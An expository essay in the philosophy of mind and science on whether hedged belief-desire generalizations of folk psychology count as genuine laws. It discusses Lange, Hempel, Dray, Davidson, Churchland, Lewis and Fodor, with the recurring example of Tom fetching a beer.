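# Ceteris paribus hedges and whether folk psychological generalizations are genuine laws

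## The belief-desire generalization and the problem with its exceptions

Folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining and predicting what people do by their beliefs, desires and similar states. If someone asks why Anna left work early, a colleague may answer that she wanted to catch the 4:30 train and thought she would miss it otherwise. The answer names a desire and a belief. It works as an explanation because speaker and listener both take for granted a general connection between what people want, what they believe and what they then do. Philosophers usually write the connection out along these lines:

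*If a person wants A and believes that doing B is the best way to get A, then, other things being equal, the person will try to do B.*

This is the belief-desire generalization, and philosophers have argued since the 1950s about what kind of statement it is. It looks like a law of psychology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011) lists it beside the claims that a lack of vitamin C causes scurvy and that prices rise with demand. Some critics reply that it is an empty statement, which no case could refute. Others hold that it is true by definition, like the statement that bachelors are unmarried.

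Much of the trouble comes from the phrase "other things being equal" in the middle of the generalization. It is a hedge, a clause that allows for exceptions, and philosophers often use the Latin form, *ceteris paribus*. The phrase probably first appeared in English print in 1662, when the economist William Petty used it to qualify a claim about the price of corn in silver. In 1890 another economist, Alfred Marshall, wrote of shutting disturbing causes away for a time "in a pound called Caeteris Paribus".

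### Tom stays on the sofa

In *How the Ceteris Paribus Laws of Physics Lie*, Keil gives a typical claim of folk psychology: if Tom wants a beer and believes there is one in the refrigerator, he will go there to get it. The problem is that Tom may have both the desire and the belief and still stay on the sofa.

Rupert (2008), in *Ceteris Paribus Laws, Component Forces, and the Nature of Special-Science Properties*, names four things that can break the connection, and each of them could happen to Tom. He may have to drive in an hour and care more about his license than about the beer. He may believe that he cannot get up because his leg is in a cast. His belief matters more here than his ability because the generalization is about trying. If his legs had gone numb without his noticing, he would still try to stand. The telephone may ring and make him forget the beer. Or he may have a stroke.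 The difficulty is that Rupert's list ends with "or …", which leaves it open-ended.

More careful wording removes some of the exceptions. One could require that Tom want the beer more than anything he would have to give up for it, that he believe he can reach the refrigerator, and that he keep the beer in mind. These conditions rule out the driving, the plaster and the telephone, but not the stroke. Strokes, seizures and carbon monoxide belong to medicine and chemistry, and a psychology of wants and beliefs has no terms for ruling them out. Fischer Servi (2005), in *On the Schiffer-Fodor Controversy over Ceteris Paribus Psychological Laws*, points to failures of this sort in the neurophysiological record, where nothing in a person's psychological states seems to explain the lapse.

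Even if one borrows the medical terms, the entries on the list need exceptions of their own. Lange (1993), in *Natural Laws and the Problem of Provisos*, makes this point about a heated metal bar. A hammer blow on the end of the bar can keep it from lengthening, but if the bar lies on a frictionless surface, a soft tap merely slides it along. Similarly, a minor stroke may leave Tom able to fetch his beer, and a telephone call may remind him to fetch it. "No strokes" therefore excludes too many cases. Narrowing it to "no strokes of the kind that keep Tom from trying" fixes this, but only by referring to the very outcome that the generalization was supposed to predict.

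Strevens (2012) reports in *Ceteris Paribus Hedges* that some writers think an exact statement of such a regularity would have to be infinitely long. The problem arises even if they are wrong, because each list of exceptions seems to leave something out, and nobody who has drawn one up can tell whether it is finished.

### What a law was supposed to be

Until the second half of the twentieth century, philosophers of science broadly agreed that a law of nature had to be true, contingent and universal, and had to support counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened if things had been different. A statement is contingent if logic and the meanings of words do not settle whether it is true, and universal if it covers every case of its kind. Keil adds the usual condition that a law mentions no particular object, place or time, so a truth about Tom alone could at most be an instance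 of a law. A strict law is one that holds without exception and so needs no hedge.

The condition about counterfactuals is meant to separate laws from accidents. Lange compares the statement that all gold cubes are smaller than one cubic mile with the same statement about cubes of uranium-235. Both are presumably true and universal in form, yet scientists treat only the one about uranium as expressing a law. Someone with enough gold could have built a cube that large, but a uranium cube would have exploded long before it reached that size.

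The belief-desire generalization supports counterfactuals. Most people would readily say that if Tom had thought the beer was in the cellar, he would have gone there. Without its hedge, however, the generalization is not universal, because it has familiar exceptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out three responses. The first is to conclude that the generalization is not a law and that psychology, along with economics and much of biology, therefore offers no genuine explanations. The second is to agree that it is not a law but deny that explanation requires laws. The third is to keep calling it a law because it plays the same role in explanation and prediction as strict laws do. The philosopher Jerry Fodor took the third position and insisted that such generalizations are both hedged and informative. Anyone who agrees with him needs to explain what the hedge means.

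### False or empty

Lange's metal bar also supplies the best-known argument that such an account will be hard to find. The law of thermal expansion, as scientists usually state it, is

ΔL = k · L₀ · ΔT,

where L₀ is the length of the bar, ΔT the change in its temperature, ΔL the change in its length, and k a constant for the metal. Without a hedge this is false, because someone may be hammering the end of the bar inward. Adding "if nobody is hammering" helps only until somebody encases the bar in a rigid jacket. The one addition that covers everything is "in the absence of other relevant factors", and that phrase does not specify which factors are relevant. The statement then amounts to no more than that the relation "holds when it holds". Many accepted laws thus seem to be either false or empty. Earman and Roberts (1999), in *Ceteris Paribus, There Is No Problem of Provisos*, get the same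 result for the law of demand: when demand rises and supply stays constant, price will rise, unless it doesn't.

The same problem arises in Tom's case. Without the hedge, the generalization is false if anyone in his position stays put. With the hedge, the prediction is that Tom will go to the refrigerator unless something interferes. If the only sign of interference is that he did not go, that prediction is true whatever he does.

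Lange credits the dilemma to the philosopher of science Carl Hempel, but the attribution is doubtful. Hempel's *Provisoes* (1988) is about an assumption that people leave unstated whenever they use a theory. They assume that nothing is at work beyond what they have taken into account. For example, if the two halves of a broken bar magnet hang close together on threads, they should swing into a straight line. They will not if a strong draft is blowing or another magnet is near, and the theory of magnetism does not rule out either. Hempel found the phrase "ceteris paribus" no help in describing this assumption ("What other things, and equal to what?"). Lange concedes that Hempel never explicitly states the dilemma, and Earman and Roberts argue that Hempel was addressing a different problem.

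Their best evidence comes from astronomy. In Newton's second law, *f = ma*, the letter *f* stands for the total force on a body. An astronomer studying two stars in orbit around each other can therefore rule out friction, magnetism, and the angelic and diabolic influences in Hempel's own examples by stating that the total force on each star equals the gravitational pull of the other. This proviso is short and definite because the theory has a term for the sum of all influences. The astronomer may still be wrong about whether the proviso is satisfied, but its meaning is clear. Folk psychology has no term for the sum of everything that bears on whether Tom gets off the sofa, including strokes, so the dilemma is a much more serious problem for a generalization about his behavior than for one about the stars.

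Saying only that people in Tom's position usually go does not remove the need for a hedge. Hempel considered and rejected this appeal to probability. The theory of magnetism contains no figure for how often drafts will disturb hanging magnets, and he thought that statements linking psychological states to behavior would need provisos even in probabilistic form. The claim about people in Tom's position is true enough, but it would fail in a population of people who all had to drive home.

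The charge of emptiness assumes that "something interfered" means no more than "it did not happen", which Lange himself denies. Physicists who use the law of thermal expansion already know roughly what counts as a disturbance, and the hedge relies on that shared knowledge. Lange (2002) also gives a nonscientific example. In the eighteenth-century British navy, a man became a commissioned officer only if he was an aristocrat, unless he was an aristocrat's protégé, or there was fraud, or he had shown unusual gallantry as a common sailor, "or something like that". The list is open, yet the sentence is still meaningful. People have a similar grasp of Tom's case. They would accept the telephone call, but not the color of his socks, as a reason for his staying put.

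This answer seems right for clear cases, but agreement about those does not settle the unclear ones, and people can still abuse a hedge they understand. Hempel discusses two cases from the history of science. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers blamed an unknown planet, and the discovery of Neptune later confirmed their explanation. When the physicist Felix Ehrenhaft measured electric charges smaller than Robert Millikan's theory allowed, Millikan suggested dust, evaporation and weak batteries as causes. Nobody ever fully traced the source of Ehrenhaft's results, although Millikan's theory held up well elsewhere. Hempel accepted that such explanations might occasionally go unconfirmed, but he warned that routinely blaming failures on unspecified disturbances would leave a theory with no predictive or explanatory force.

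### Vacuous and analytic

The word "empty" has so far covered two complaints that need different answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on ceteris paribus laws treats them as one. It glosses the hedged law as "All As are Bs or not-(All As are Bs)" and infers that the law is analytic, or true in virtue of the meanings of its words. Lipton, in *All Else Being Equal*, describes the trouble more exactly. The hedge seems either to leave a blank in the sentence ("everything that is F and ____ is G"), so that it is not a proper statement, or to turn it into the tautology that all Fs are G except those that are not. Either way, the hedged statement is vacuous. It excludes nothing, because one can attribute every counterexample to the hedge.

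A vacuous hedge will protect any sentence. "If Tom wants a beer and believes there is one in the refrigerator, he will stand on his head, unless something interferes" is as safe as the original if interference means only that he did not do it, whatever "wants" and "believes" mean. The charge of analyticity, by contrast, depends entirely on the meanings of those words. On this view, part of wanting a beer is being disposed to get one when one knows where it is and nothing stands in the way. The headstand sentence is then no longer safe, because wanting a beer involves no tendency to stand on one's head. The original sentence also restricts how one may describe Tom, which a vacuous generalization would not do. If he stays on the sofa and nothing has interfered, one has to withdraw either the claim that he wants a beer or the claim that he believes there is one in the refrigerator.

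To answer the charge of vacuity, a defender has to say what counts as interference in terms that someone could check without first finding out whether Tom got up. This would not answer the charge of analyticity, since a statement with a clear hedge may still be true by definition. To answer that charge, the defender has to show that the generalization could have been false, for instance by describing without contradiction a creature that wants a beer, knows where to get it, faces no interference and never moves. Showing this would not make the hedge any clearer.

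### Kinds of hedge

"Other things being equal" is also ambiguous, and on some readings it is harmless. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz distinguished comparative from exclusive hedges in 2002. A comparative hedge requires other factors to be the same in two situations. For example, other things being equal, more alcohol in a driver's blood makes an accident more likely. This claim compares a driver who has drunk more with one who has drunk less, on the same road in the same weather. The weather may be bad, as long as it is equally bad for both. Factors that the alcohol itself changes, such as reaction time, need not stay fixed. Experimenters can test such claims by random assignment, without knowing all the other factors.

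An exclusive hedge requires that disturbing factors be absent. For example, planets move in ellipses, other things being equal, only if no appreciable force besides the sun's acts on them. Holding a large disturbing force constant would not be enough. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright suggested "other things being right" as a better translation of "ceteris paribus" in this sense.

The belief-desire generalization, as philosophers usually state it, carries an exclusive hedge. A related, comparative claim is that the more Tom wants a beer, with everything else held fixed, the more likely he is to get up. This claim is different, more modest and easier to test, but it still has exceptions. If the things held fixed include a severe stroke, Tom will stay where he is however much he wants a beer. The comparative claim therefore needs an exclusive hedge too, to mark the limits within which it holds.

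Exclusive hedges may be definite or indefinite. A definite hedge abbreviates a condition that the speaker could have written out. "Other things being equal, As are Bs" is then short for "for every *d*, if A(*d*) and C(*d*), then B(*d*)", where C is the condition that the excluded disturbances are absent. The completed statement is a strict law, or at least a candidate for one. A hedge is indefinite when nobody can write out C. The stock example is "Birds can fly", because even after we exclude penguins and birds with broken wings or oil on their feathers, there will be other birds that cannot fly. The hedge in Tom's generalization is also exclusive and indefinite, which is the kind that Lange's dilemma threatens.

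### Realism and eliminativism

The dispute is of interest largely for what it might show about the mind. Philosophers call beliefs and desires propositional attitudes because each is directed at a proposition, such as that there is beer in the refrigerator. Intentional realism is the view that these states exist, have content, and cause behavior in virtue of that content. On this view, Tom walks to the refrigerator and not to the bathroom because of what his belief is about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997) contrasts this with less committed views, such as Daniel Dennett's, on which talk of beliefs is a useful device for quick prediction. Eliminativism is the view that folk psychology is a false theory and that beliefs and desires do not exist. If it is right, Stich and Ravenscroft (1994) point out in *What is folk psychology?*, Lincoln did not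 sign the Emancipation Proclamation because he wanted to abolish slavery or because he thought it would weaken the Confederacy, since there are no wants or thoughts. If the belief-desire generalization were false, that would help the eliminativist. If it were vacuous, the realist would lose a law to explain actions with. If it were analytic, both would have a problem, because a truth by definition cannot be part of a false theory and does not look like a discovery about causes. A realist who thinks that causal explanation needs no laws can accept any of these verdicts and still hold that beliefs exist.

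## Is the generalization true by definition? Dray, Davidson, Churchland and Lewis, 1957 to 1981

An influential early attack on the idea that a law connects reasons with actions came from the philosophy of history. In the 1940s and 1950s many philosophers accepted what William Dray called the covering law model, on which explaining an event means deducing it from a general law and a description of the circumstances. Hempel and Karl Popper were among its main defenders. Popper thought that historians leave their laws unstated because the laws are trivial. On this view, the explanation of why Poland could not resist partition in 1772 relies on the law that an army never defeats one that is vastly larger and about as well armed and led.

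Dray objected in *Laws and Explanation in History* (1957) that historians do not explain the actions of individuals in this way. One of his examples is Louis XIV, who withdrew military pressure from Holland in the summer of 1688, leaving William of Orange free to invade England. The historian G. M. Trevelyan explained that Louis expected the invasion to start a long civil war, during which he could conquer Europe at leisure. Louis was wrong, but the explanation shows why the withdrawal looked sensible to him. Dray called this a rational explanation. It reconstructs a calculation that leads from the agent's beliefs, purposes and principles to the action, and it presents the action as "the thing to have done". The agent need not have consciously gone through the calculation.

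Such an explanation is general in a sense, because a good reason for Louis would be a good reason for anyone sufficiently like him in a similar position. Dray held that the general statement behind it is a principle of action ("in a situation of this type, the thing to do is x") and not an empirical law ("in a situation of this type, people do x"). A person who fails to do x refutes the law but not the principle, since people sometimes fail to do what they have reason to do. Dray thought that many failures would count against the principle but would not force anyone to withdraw it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites these pages of Dray's book as a source for the belief-desire generalization, which is a little odd, because Dray was arguing there that such statements are not empirical generalizations.

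Hempel replied that a norm cannot explain why somebody did something. *Dray on Rational Explanation* (1966) sets out both patterns of explanation. Dray infers "A did x" from "A was in situation C" and "in C, the thing to do is x". Hempel replaces the norm with two descriptive premises, that A was a rational agent and that any rational agent in C will probably do x. Hempel was right that Dray's premises leave a gap, since people do not always do the thing to do. But if a rational agent is by definition someone who usually does the thing to do, Hempel's premise about rational agents is not an empirical law either.

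Several followers of Wittgenstein, among them A. I. Melden and Elizabeth Anscombe, thought that the connection between reasons and actions is one of meaning. Carvalho (1993), in *Paul M. Churchland*, gives what she considers their best arguments. Suppose that a man announces an intention, says how he means to carry it out, and then does nothing, although nothing has stopped him and he shows no sign of having changed his mind. People would doubt his sincerity or his grasp of the situation. They would say that he never had the intention, rather than that a prediction about him had failed. If he does act, they treat the action as part of what entitles them to say he had the intention, not as confirmation of a causal hypothesis.

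### Churchland's six conditions

In 1970 the philosopher Paul Churchland tried to restore the covering law model in a paper called "The Logical Character of Action-Explanations". He collected the ordinary objections to statements of the form "X did A because he wanted G" and turned each into a condition. The result is a proposed law: for any person X, goal G and action A, X does A if

1. X wants G;
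2. X believes that doing A is, in the circumstances, a way to get G;
3. X knows of no other way to get G that he likes as well as A or better;
4. X has no other want that, in the circumstances, overrides his want for G;
5. X knows how to do A;
6. X is able to do A.

Conditions 1 and 2 are the familiar desire and belief. We can often check them before Tom moves by asking him what he would like or by noticing that he put the beer in the refrigerator himself. Condition 3 deals with the possibility that Tom would rather have his sister bring him the beer, and we can ask him about that too. Condition 5 covers cases like a man who wants to open a safe and believes that dialing the right combination will open it. He is able to turn the dial but does not know the combination. If he hits on it by accident, opening the safe was not something he did in the full sense. Carvalho points out that conditions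 5 and 6 differ from the first four, because denying either of them means denying that A was X's action at all, whereas denying one of the first four only suggests that X did A for some other reason.

Conditions 4 and 6 are harder to check independently. If Tom stays on the sofa, we can say he came to want rest more than a beer, but the only evidence for this may be that he stayed. "Able" is similarly flexible. A stroke makes Tom unable to reach the refrigerator, and so does anything else that would stop him, so condition 6 excludes many of the cases the old hedge excluded, though it is not worded as a hedge. Churchland also gave a version on which conditions 1 to 4 are enough for X to *try* to do A. This is nearly the belief-desire generalization. It does not mention ability, so a seizure that prevents Tom from even trying is a counterexample.

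Churchland considered the objection that his law is false because of akrasia, or weakness of will, in which people seem to act against their own preferences. He replied that the weak-willed person cannot make the comparisons that conditions 3 and 4 call for. As Carvalho reports it, this reply is unconvincing. Both conditions are negative, so a person who makes no comparisons satisfies them trivially, and if he then fails to act, he still looks like a counterexample. Churchland also replied that he found it hard to imagine the law failing for someone who could still be said to have wants and preferences. If it did fail, he added, one could always insert "in the absence of deviating factors", but this brings back the hedge that the six conditions were supposed to spell out.

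Because a counterexample is so hard to imagine, the law may seem analytic. Churchland accepted that we could hardly give it up without badly damaging the concepts of wanting, believing and preferring. But he thought that giving up the conservation of mass-energy would do the same damage to modern physics, and nobody concludes that conservation is true by definition. He thought the two cases differed at most in degree.

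The history of physics supports him. Around 1930, electrons from radioactive decay seemed to carry away less energy than the atoms had lost. Wolfgang Pauli proposed an unseen particle, the neutrino, to preserve the conservation of energy, while Niels Bohr was willing to consider that energy is not conserved in each such decay. Bohr was wrong, but he was not contradicting himself, as he would have been if he had proposed a married bachelor. A principle can therefore be deeply entrenched without being analytic. However, experiments detected the neutrino in 1956, and it is less clear what would count as detecting a hidden desire to rest.

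Churchland's case against Dray was stronger. If Tom had thought that the beer was in the cellar, he would have gone there, but a principle about what is reasonable supports only the weaker claim that it would have been reasonable for him to go there. Churchland still agreed with Dray that deducing an action from a law is not enough to explain it as an action. Campbell (1993), in *Reasons, Causes, and Eliminative Materialism*, gives Churchland's example of someone who boils water because he wants coffee. Boiling the water is the same event as raising its vapor pressure to a certain level. One can therefore deduce from the law that he raised the vapor pressure, but if he has never heard of vapor pressure, his wants and beliefs did not make raising it reasonable to him.

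### Davidson's case against strict laws

Donald Davidson agreed with Churchland that reasons are causes, but he did not think a law about reasons was needed to make them so. His 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" starts from a gap in accounts like Dray's. Someone may have a good reason to do something, and do it, but for a different reason. Tom may want a beer, know where it is and walk to the refrigerator, but only to get milk for the cat. Davidson saw no better candidate than causation for what distinguishes "he went and he wanted a beer" from "he went *because* he wanted a beer".

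He also answered Melden and Anscombe, who inferred from the connection in meaning that reasons cannot be causes. "The cause of the fire caused the fire" is true by logic alone, but the fire still had a cause. The choice of words for the two events affects whether a causal statement is analytic, but not whether one event caused the other. So even if the belief-desire generalization were analytic, Tom's desire could still have caused him to get up.

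Davidson did think that wherever there is causation there is a strict law. But the law need not use the words people use to report the cause. In an example that Campbell quotes, a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*. Nobody would look for a law connecting events reported on those pages, and Davidson thought it only slightly less ridiculous to look for one connecting hurricanes and catastrophes. The strict law would be about things like air pressure and the strength of materials. In the same way, the law behind Tom's walk to the refrigerator may belong to neurology or physics.

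In "Mental Events" (1970) Davidson argued that it has to. As Keil describes it, he distinguished two ways of improving a rough generalization. A homonomic generalization, such as the law of thermal expansion, can be made more exact by adding conditions in its own vocabulary, in this case pressure and mechanical stress. A heteronomic generalization can be made exact only by changing to another vocabulary, and Davidson put the generalizations of folk psychology in this class. No amount of detail about Tom's wants and beliefs, for example, will exclude strokes and seizures.

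Davidson's deeper argument is about what it takes to have beliefs and desires. He compared them to length. Suppose that rod *a* seems longer than *b*, *b* longer than *c*, and *c* longer than *a*. We would conclude that the measurements were wrong or that the rods had changed, not that we had discovered something surprising about length, because without such consistency there is nothing to measure. Similarly, someone who interprets another person has to find that person's beliefs mostly consistent and their actions mostly reasonable given those beliefs. Otherwise there are no grounds for ascribing beliefs and desires at all. Davidson returned to this theme in 1974, arguing that rationality is part of what makes a state a belief or a desire, whereas the physical sciences place no such requirement on the states they describe. He concluded that no strict law could connect mental descriptions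 with physical ones.

Davidson combined this with two other claims: that mental events cause physical ones, and that causes and effects fall under strict laws. If no strict law is about beliefs and desires as such, the events in Tom's thinking must also have physical descriptions under which strict laws apply to them. Davidson called this view anomalous monism. It is "monism" because each mental event is a physical event, and "anomalous" because no strict law covers it as a mental event. The view does not imply that every desire for beer is the same kind of brain event.

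The comparison with length establishes less than Davidson needed. Length has its own consistency requirements, yet it appears in some of the best laws of physics. According to Keil, the philosopher Robert Klee objected in 1992 that physics would have no laws either if it had to meet Davidson's conditions. In Davidson's argument, psychology differs from physics because physics is meant to be a closed system, with a standard description in its own terms for everything that can affect the events it covers. Psychology is not closed, which Campbell traces to holism, the fact that a belief leads to action only together with indefinitely many other beliefs and desires. Tom's stroke is a simpler illustration that psychology is not closed. This is a good reason to think that psychology has no strict laws, although Fodor later answered that a law need not be strict.

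Davidson's view supports only a limited version of the charge that the generalization is analytic. The requirement of rationality applies to a person's attitudes and actions as a whole. If nothing Tom did ever made sense in light of his supposed wants, he would have no wants. But he can want the beer this evening and still stay on the sofa for no reason.

Intentional realists have a different complaint about anomalous monism. If strict laws apply to Tom's desire only under its physical description, the desire can still cause what he does, but its content, that it is a desire for *beer*, seems to make no difference. Ted Honderich raised this objection, and Campbell thinks it succeeds.

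### Lewis and the platitudes

David Lewis gave a more exact account of how a theory can define its own terms and still be open to refutation. In *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972), he held that identifications like that of water with H₂O can follow from the scientific theories themselves, and that identifications of mental states with neural states would follow in the same way. Philosophers had usually described the water identification as a posit scientists chose to simplify their theories.

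He explained the idea with a detective story. A detective tells the guests in a country house that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr. Body, and describes what each of them did. The story gives the name "X" a meaning without explicitly defining it. X is whoever did the things the story attributes to X. If the guests then learn that Plum, Peacock and Mustard did those things, they can deduce that X is Plum. If nobody did them, there is no X.

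Lewis proposed to treat "belief", "desire" and the other everyday mental terms in the same way. The story consists of the platitudes about the mind, the things that everybody knows about how mental states result from what people perceive, affect one another and lead to behavior. The belief-desire generalization would be among them. Write the whole collection as T(*b*, *d*, …), where *b* stands for belief, *d* for desire, and so on. Replacing the mental terms with variables gives what logicians call a Ramsey sentence, after the philosopher F. P. Ramsey:

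R: there are states *x*, *y*, … such that T(*x*, *y*, …).

It asserts that something or other plays the roles the platitudes describe. The remaining part of the theory is a conditional:

If R, then T(*b*, *d*, …).

This makes belief and desire the states that play those roles, if any do. Together R and the conditional are logically equivalent to the original theory, but they differ in status. R is an empirical claim that could turn out to be false. The conditional is true by definition, and it does not imply that anyone has a single belief. (Lewis's own version also required that only one set of states fit.)

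The states that play these roles in human beings are presumably brain states. The physical state that plays a mental state's role in a given creature is called the realizer of that mental state. In *Reduction of Mind*, Lewis describes mental states as only contingently identical to neural ones, because some other state could have played the role instead.

On this account the belief-desire generalization is not analytic by itself. It implies nothing about Tom unless he has beliefs and desires, and whether anyone has them is an empirical question. Lewis also allowed that some of the platitudes may be mistaken, since states that fit most of them well enough still count as beliefs and desires. So the generalization might itself be one of the false platitudes, though it is hard to see how a state could count as desire if people never tended to pursue what they wanted. A weaker claim does seem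 to be true by definition, namely that if people have beliefs and desires at all, most of them mostly act accordingly. This allows for an individual who wants a beer, knows where it is, faces no interference and never moves, but not for a whole species of such individuals. In a 1980 paper on pain, Lewis argued that a person can be in a mental state that plays its usual role in other people but not in him.

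Lewis regarded the question of what the platitudes are as an empirical one about what people commonly believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that he assumed ordinary people define mental states by their causes and effects, which was his own theory, and that his intuitions are therefore a poor guide to what they think.

### Reading desires off behavior

Whatever its logical status, the generalization can be used in a way that makes it useless for prediction. Suppose an observer infers what Tom wants only from what he does. If Tom goes to the refrigerator, the observer concludes that he wanted a beer. If Tom stays put, the observer concludes that he wanted to rest more than he wanted a beer, and if he stands on his head, that he wanted to do that most. The generalization fits every time, because one can prove that any behavior fits some set of goals. The observer can therefore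 explain everything Tom has done but cannot predict what he will do next.

Davidson answered part of this in 1963. To call a sugar cube soluble is to say only that it dissolves when placed in water. But a desire also shows in feelings and in actions other than the one being explained, and people usually know what they want without observing themselves. Tom may have complained of thirst, asked whether there was any beer left, and turned down an offer of tea. An observer can use this evidence to ascribe the desire before Tom moves, so the prediction that he will go to the refrigerator can fail.

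The observer could still rescue the generalization by saying that Tom changed his mind. Philosophers often compare this with Newton's second law, *f = ma*, which also looks like a definition on its own, because a physicist can always explain an unexpected acceleration by supposing that some force was acting. The law becomes testable when other laws supply the force. For example, if a spring pulls with 10 newtons for every meter of stretch, it exerts 2 newtons when stretched by 0.2 meters. A half-kilogram cart attached to the spring on a smooth track should then accelerate at 4 meters per second squared. If it accelerates at 3, something is wrong, though perhaps with the spring or the track and not with Newton's law.

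Charles Chihara and Jerry Fodor had argued along similar lines in 1965, using the example of the cloud chamber, a device in which charged particles leave trails of mist. As Carvalho explains, physicists accepted the connection between particles and trails because the theory containing it explained and predicted so much. They did not define a charged particle by its trail, or first observe the particles in some other way and then find that trails went with them. Chihara and Fodor thought that the connection between mental states and behavior could have the same kind of support.

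Campbell reports that Churchland later compared a psychological generalization directly with Newton's second law: if something has mass *m* and a net force *f* acts on it, it accelerates at *f/m*; and if someone hopes that *p* and discovers that *p*, he is pleased that *p*. Physical laws rely on relations between numbers, while psychological ones rely on logical relations between propositions.

The comparison shows that a statement can help fix the meanings of its terms and still belong to a theory with empirical content, but not how much content folk psychology has. Physics has separate laws for springs, gravity and electric charge that each give the size of the force. Folk psychology has rough equivalents, such as that people who have gone without water want to drink, but nothing that specifies how strong Tom's desire for beer is or how long it will last. After the fact, an observer can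 therefore adjust the desires attributed to Tom more freely than a physicist can adjust the pull of a spring. The generalization still predicts something, but only as much as the independent evidence about Tom's wants and beliefs allows.

### Empirical and probably false

If the generalizations of folk psychology are empirical, they may also be wrong. Churchland drew this conclusion in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* (1981). He still held that explanations of action presuppose laws, if only "rough and ready ones", and that one can reconstruct a network of them from how people explain and anticipate one another's behavior. But he now argued that the network is probably a false theory and that neuroscience would eventually replace it.

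Churchland's 1981 position is largely consistent with his 1970 one. In 1970 he could hardly imagine the law failing for someone who still had wants, and in 1981 he suggested that people might have no wants. In Lewis's terms, he denied R: if nothing in the brain comes close to playing the roles that the platitudes describe, the words "belief" and "desire" name nothing. An analytic link between having desires and acting on them does not rule this out, since it applies only to creatures that have desires. Stich and Ravenscroft report that eliminativists typically grant most of what their critics say about the normative or analytic side of folk psychology and reply that it makes little difference. Campbell objects to eliminativism on different grounds, arguing that explanations by reasons are not causal explanations at all, so a better theory of causes would not compete with them.

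Churchland's evidence was that folk psychology explains little about sleep, learning, memory, mental illness or differences in intelligence, that it has hardly changed since the ancient Greeks, and that it fits poorly with what the other sciences have found out about human beings. The gaps show that the theory is incomplete, but it could still be right about why Tom went to the refrigerator. The lack of progress is also ambiguous, since people may have left the theory alone because it served them well enough.

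Churchland's historical comparisons make a better argument. Eighteenth-century scientists explained heating and cooling by the movement of a fluid called caloric. Their theory accounted for many familiar facts about hot and cold objects, but caloric does not exist. Successful everyday predictions would therefore not be enough to show that beliefs and desires exist, although a poor record of prediction would make his conclusion much easier to accept.

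## Fodor's case for hedged psychological laws, 1974 to 1989

Jerry Fodor agreed with Churchland that folk psychology is an empirical theory, but thought much of it was true. He also accepted Davidson's conclusion that psychology has no strict laws, but did not think this mattered much. In his view, only basic physics has strict laws, and geologists and economists explain things without them.

### Why laws above physics have exceptions

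Fodor called every science except basic physics a "special science". Many philosophers expected all of them to reduce to physics eventually. Millikan (1999), in *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"*, illustrates the simplest kind of reduction with the cooks' rule that baking soda bubbles when mixed with something sour. Chemists identify baking soda with NaHCO₃, a sour taste with the presence of hydrogen ions, and the gas in the bubbles with carbon dioxide. They can then derive the cooks' rule from chemistry.

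Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, put the requirements in general form. Suppose that a special science has the law

S₁x → S₂x,

meaning roughly that S₁ situations bring about S₂ situations. To reduce it to physics, one needs two bridge laws that match its terms with physical terms, and a physical law that connects those:

S₁x ⇄ P₁x, S₂x ⇄ P₂x, P₁x → P₂x.

Fodor doubted that the bridge laws exist in most cases. His example was Gresham's law, the economic principle that bad money drives out good. People may pay with wampum, dollar bills or checks. Each payment is a physical event, but payments have nothing in common that would interest a physicist. Joining all their physical descriptions with "or" would not produce a term that appears in any law of physics, and the list would also have to cover forms of money that nobody has invented yet.

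The nervous system may produce the same psychological result through many different neural processes, and a machine with no neurons might have the same psychology as a person. This possibility, which philosophers call multiple realization, allowed Fodor to hold that every mental event is a physical event without holding that every kind of mental state is a kind of brain state.

Multiple realization also gave him an explanation of exceptions. If the bridge laws and the physical law above are all strict, the special law must be strict too. But people have lapses that physiologists can explain and psychologists cannot ("Even where the spirit is willing, the flesh is often weak"). Fodor therefore replaced the bridge law with a looser statement:

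S₁x ⇄ P₁x or P₂x or … or Pₙx.

Physical laws may lead from most physical realizers of S₁ to some realizer of S₂, but from one, say P₇, to something else. A creature whose S₁ state is P₇ will then be an exception to the psychological law that S₁ leads to S₂, although no physical law has failed. Economists could eliminate such exceptions by treating every physical form of money as a separate kind, but they would then have nothing general to say about money. Fodor thought scientists do better to keep the general law, accept the exceptions, and expect a lower-level science to explain them.

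This shows how a law with exceptions can coexist with strict physical laws, but it leaves out the most common sort of exception. Tom usually stays on the sofa because something interferes, such as a ringing telephone or a burst artery, and not because his desire for beer has an unusual realizer. Without the interference, the same brain state would have sent him to the refrigerator. Strevens therefore attributes the exceptions mainly to the absence of conditions that the underlying mechanism needs to work.

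Fodor's scheme also sets no limit on how many exceptions a law may have. Suppose one rare realizer of wanting a beer leads people to stand on their heads, and none of the others does. "People who want a beer stand on their heads" would then fit the scheme as well as the belief-desire generalization does, even though nearly every case would be an exception. Fitting the scheme is therefore not enough to show that the belief-desire generalization deserves to be called a law.

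Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument Against Reductionism*, criticizes the inference from multiple realization to the falsity of reductionism. He takes reductionism to include the claim that physics can explain every individual occurrence that the special sciences can. Fodor's account of exceptions needs something like this claim, since a lower-level science has to explain each exception.

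### The flight to Arizona

Fodor's main evidence for the generalization was its success in everyday prediction. The first chapter of *Psychosemantics* (1987), which Bermúdez (2006) reprints in *Philosophy of Psychology*, opens with a mistaken inference from *A Midsummer Night's Dream*. Hermia's lover Lysander has vanished during a night in the woods. She reasons that he loves her and would not have left her there willingly, so he has probably come to harm. She suspects Demetrius, who wants her for himself and regards a living Lysander as an obstacle. According to Fodor, she is relying on a version of the belief-desire generalization that if someone wants P, thinks P will not happen without Q, and thinks they can bring about Q, then, other things being equal, they will try to bring about Q.

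Hermia is wrong because a fairy has interfered, which her theory does not account for. The hedge also has to cover more ordinary exceptions. Demetrius might believe that he could win Hermia only by murder, and that he could get away with it, but still think that winning her was not worth committing murder.

Fodor thought such failures make good theater because they are conspicuous, while successes are so common that nobody notices them. In his example, a stranger in Arizona telephones his New York office and asks him to lecture there next Tuesday. Fodor says he will be at the airport on the 3 p.m. flight. Days later, and thousands of miles away, he gets off the plane and the stranger is there to meet him. If he fails to appear, the airline is more likely to be at fault than the theory. The best way to find out where Fodor's body will be next Thursday is to ask him, and mechanics would be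 no help.

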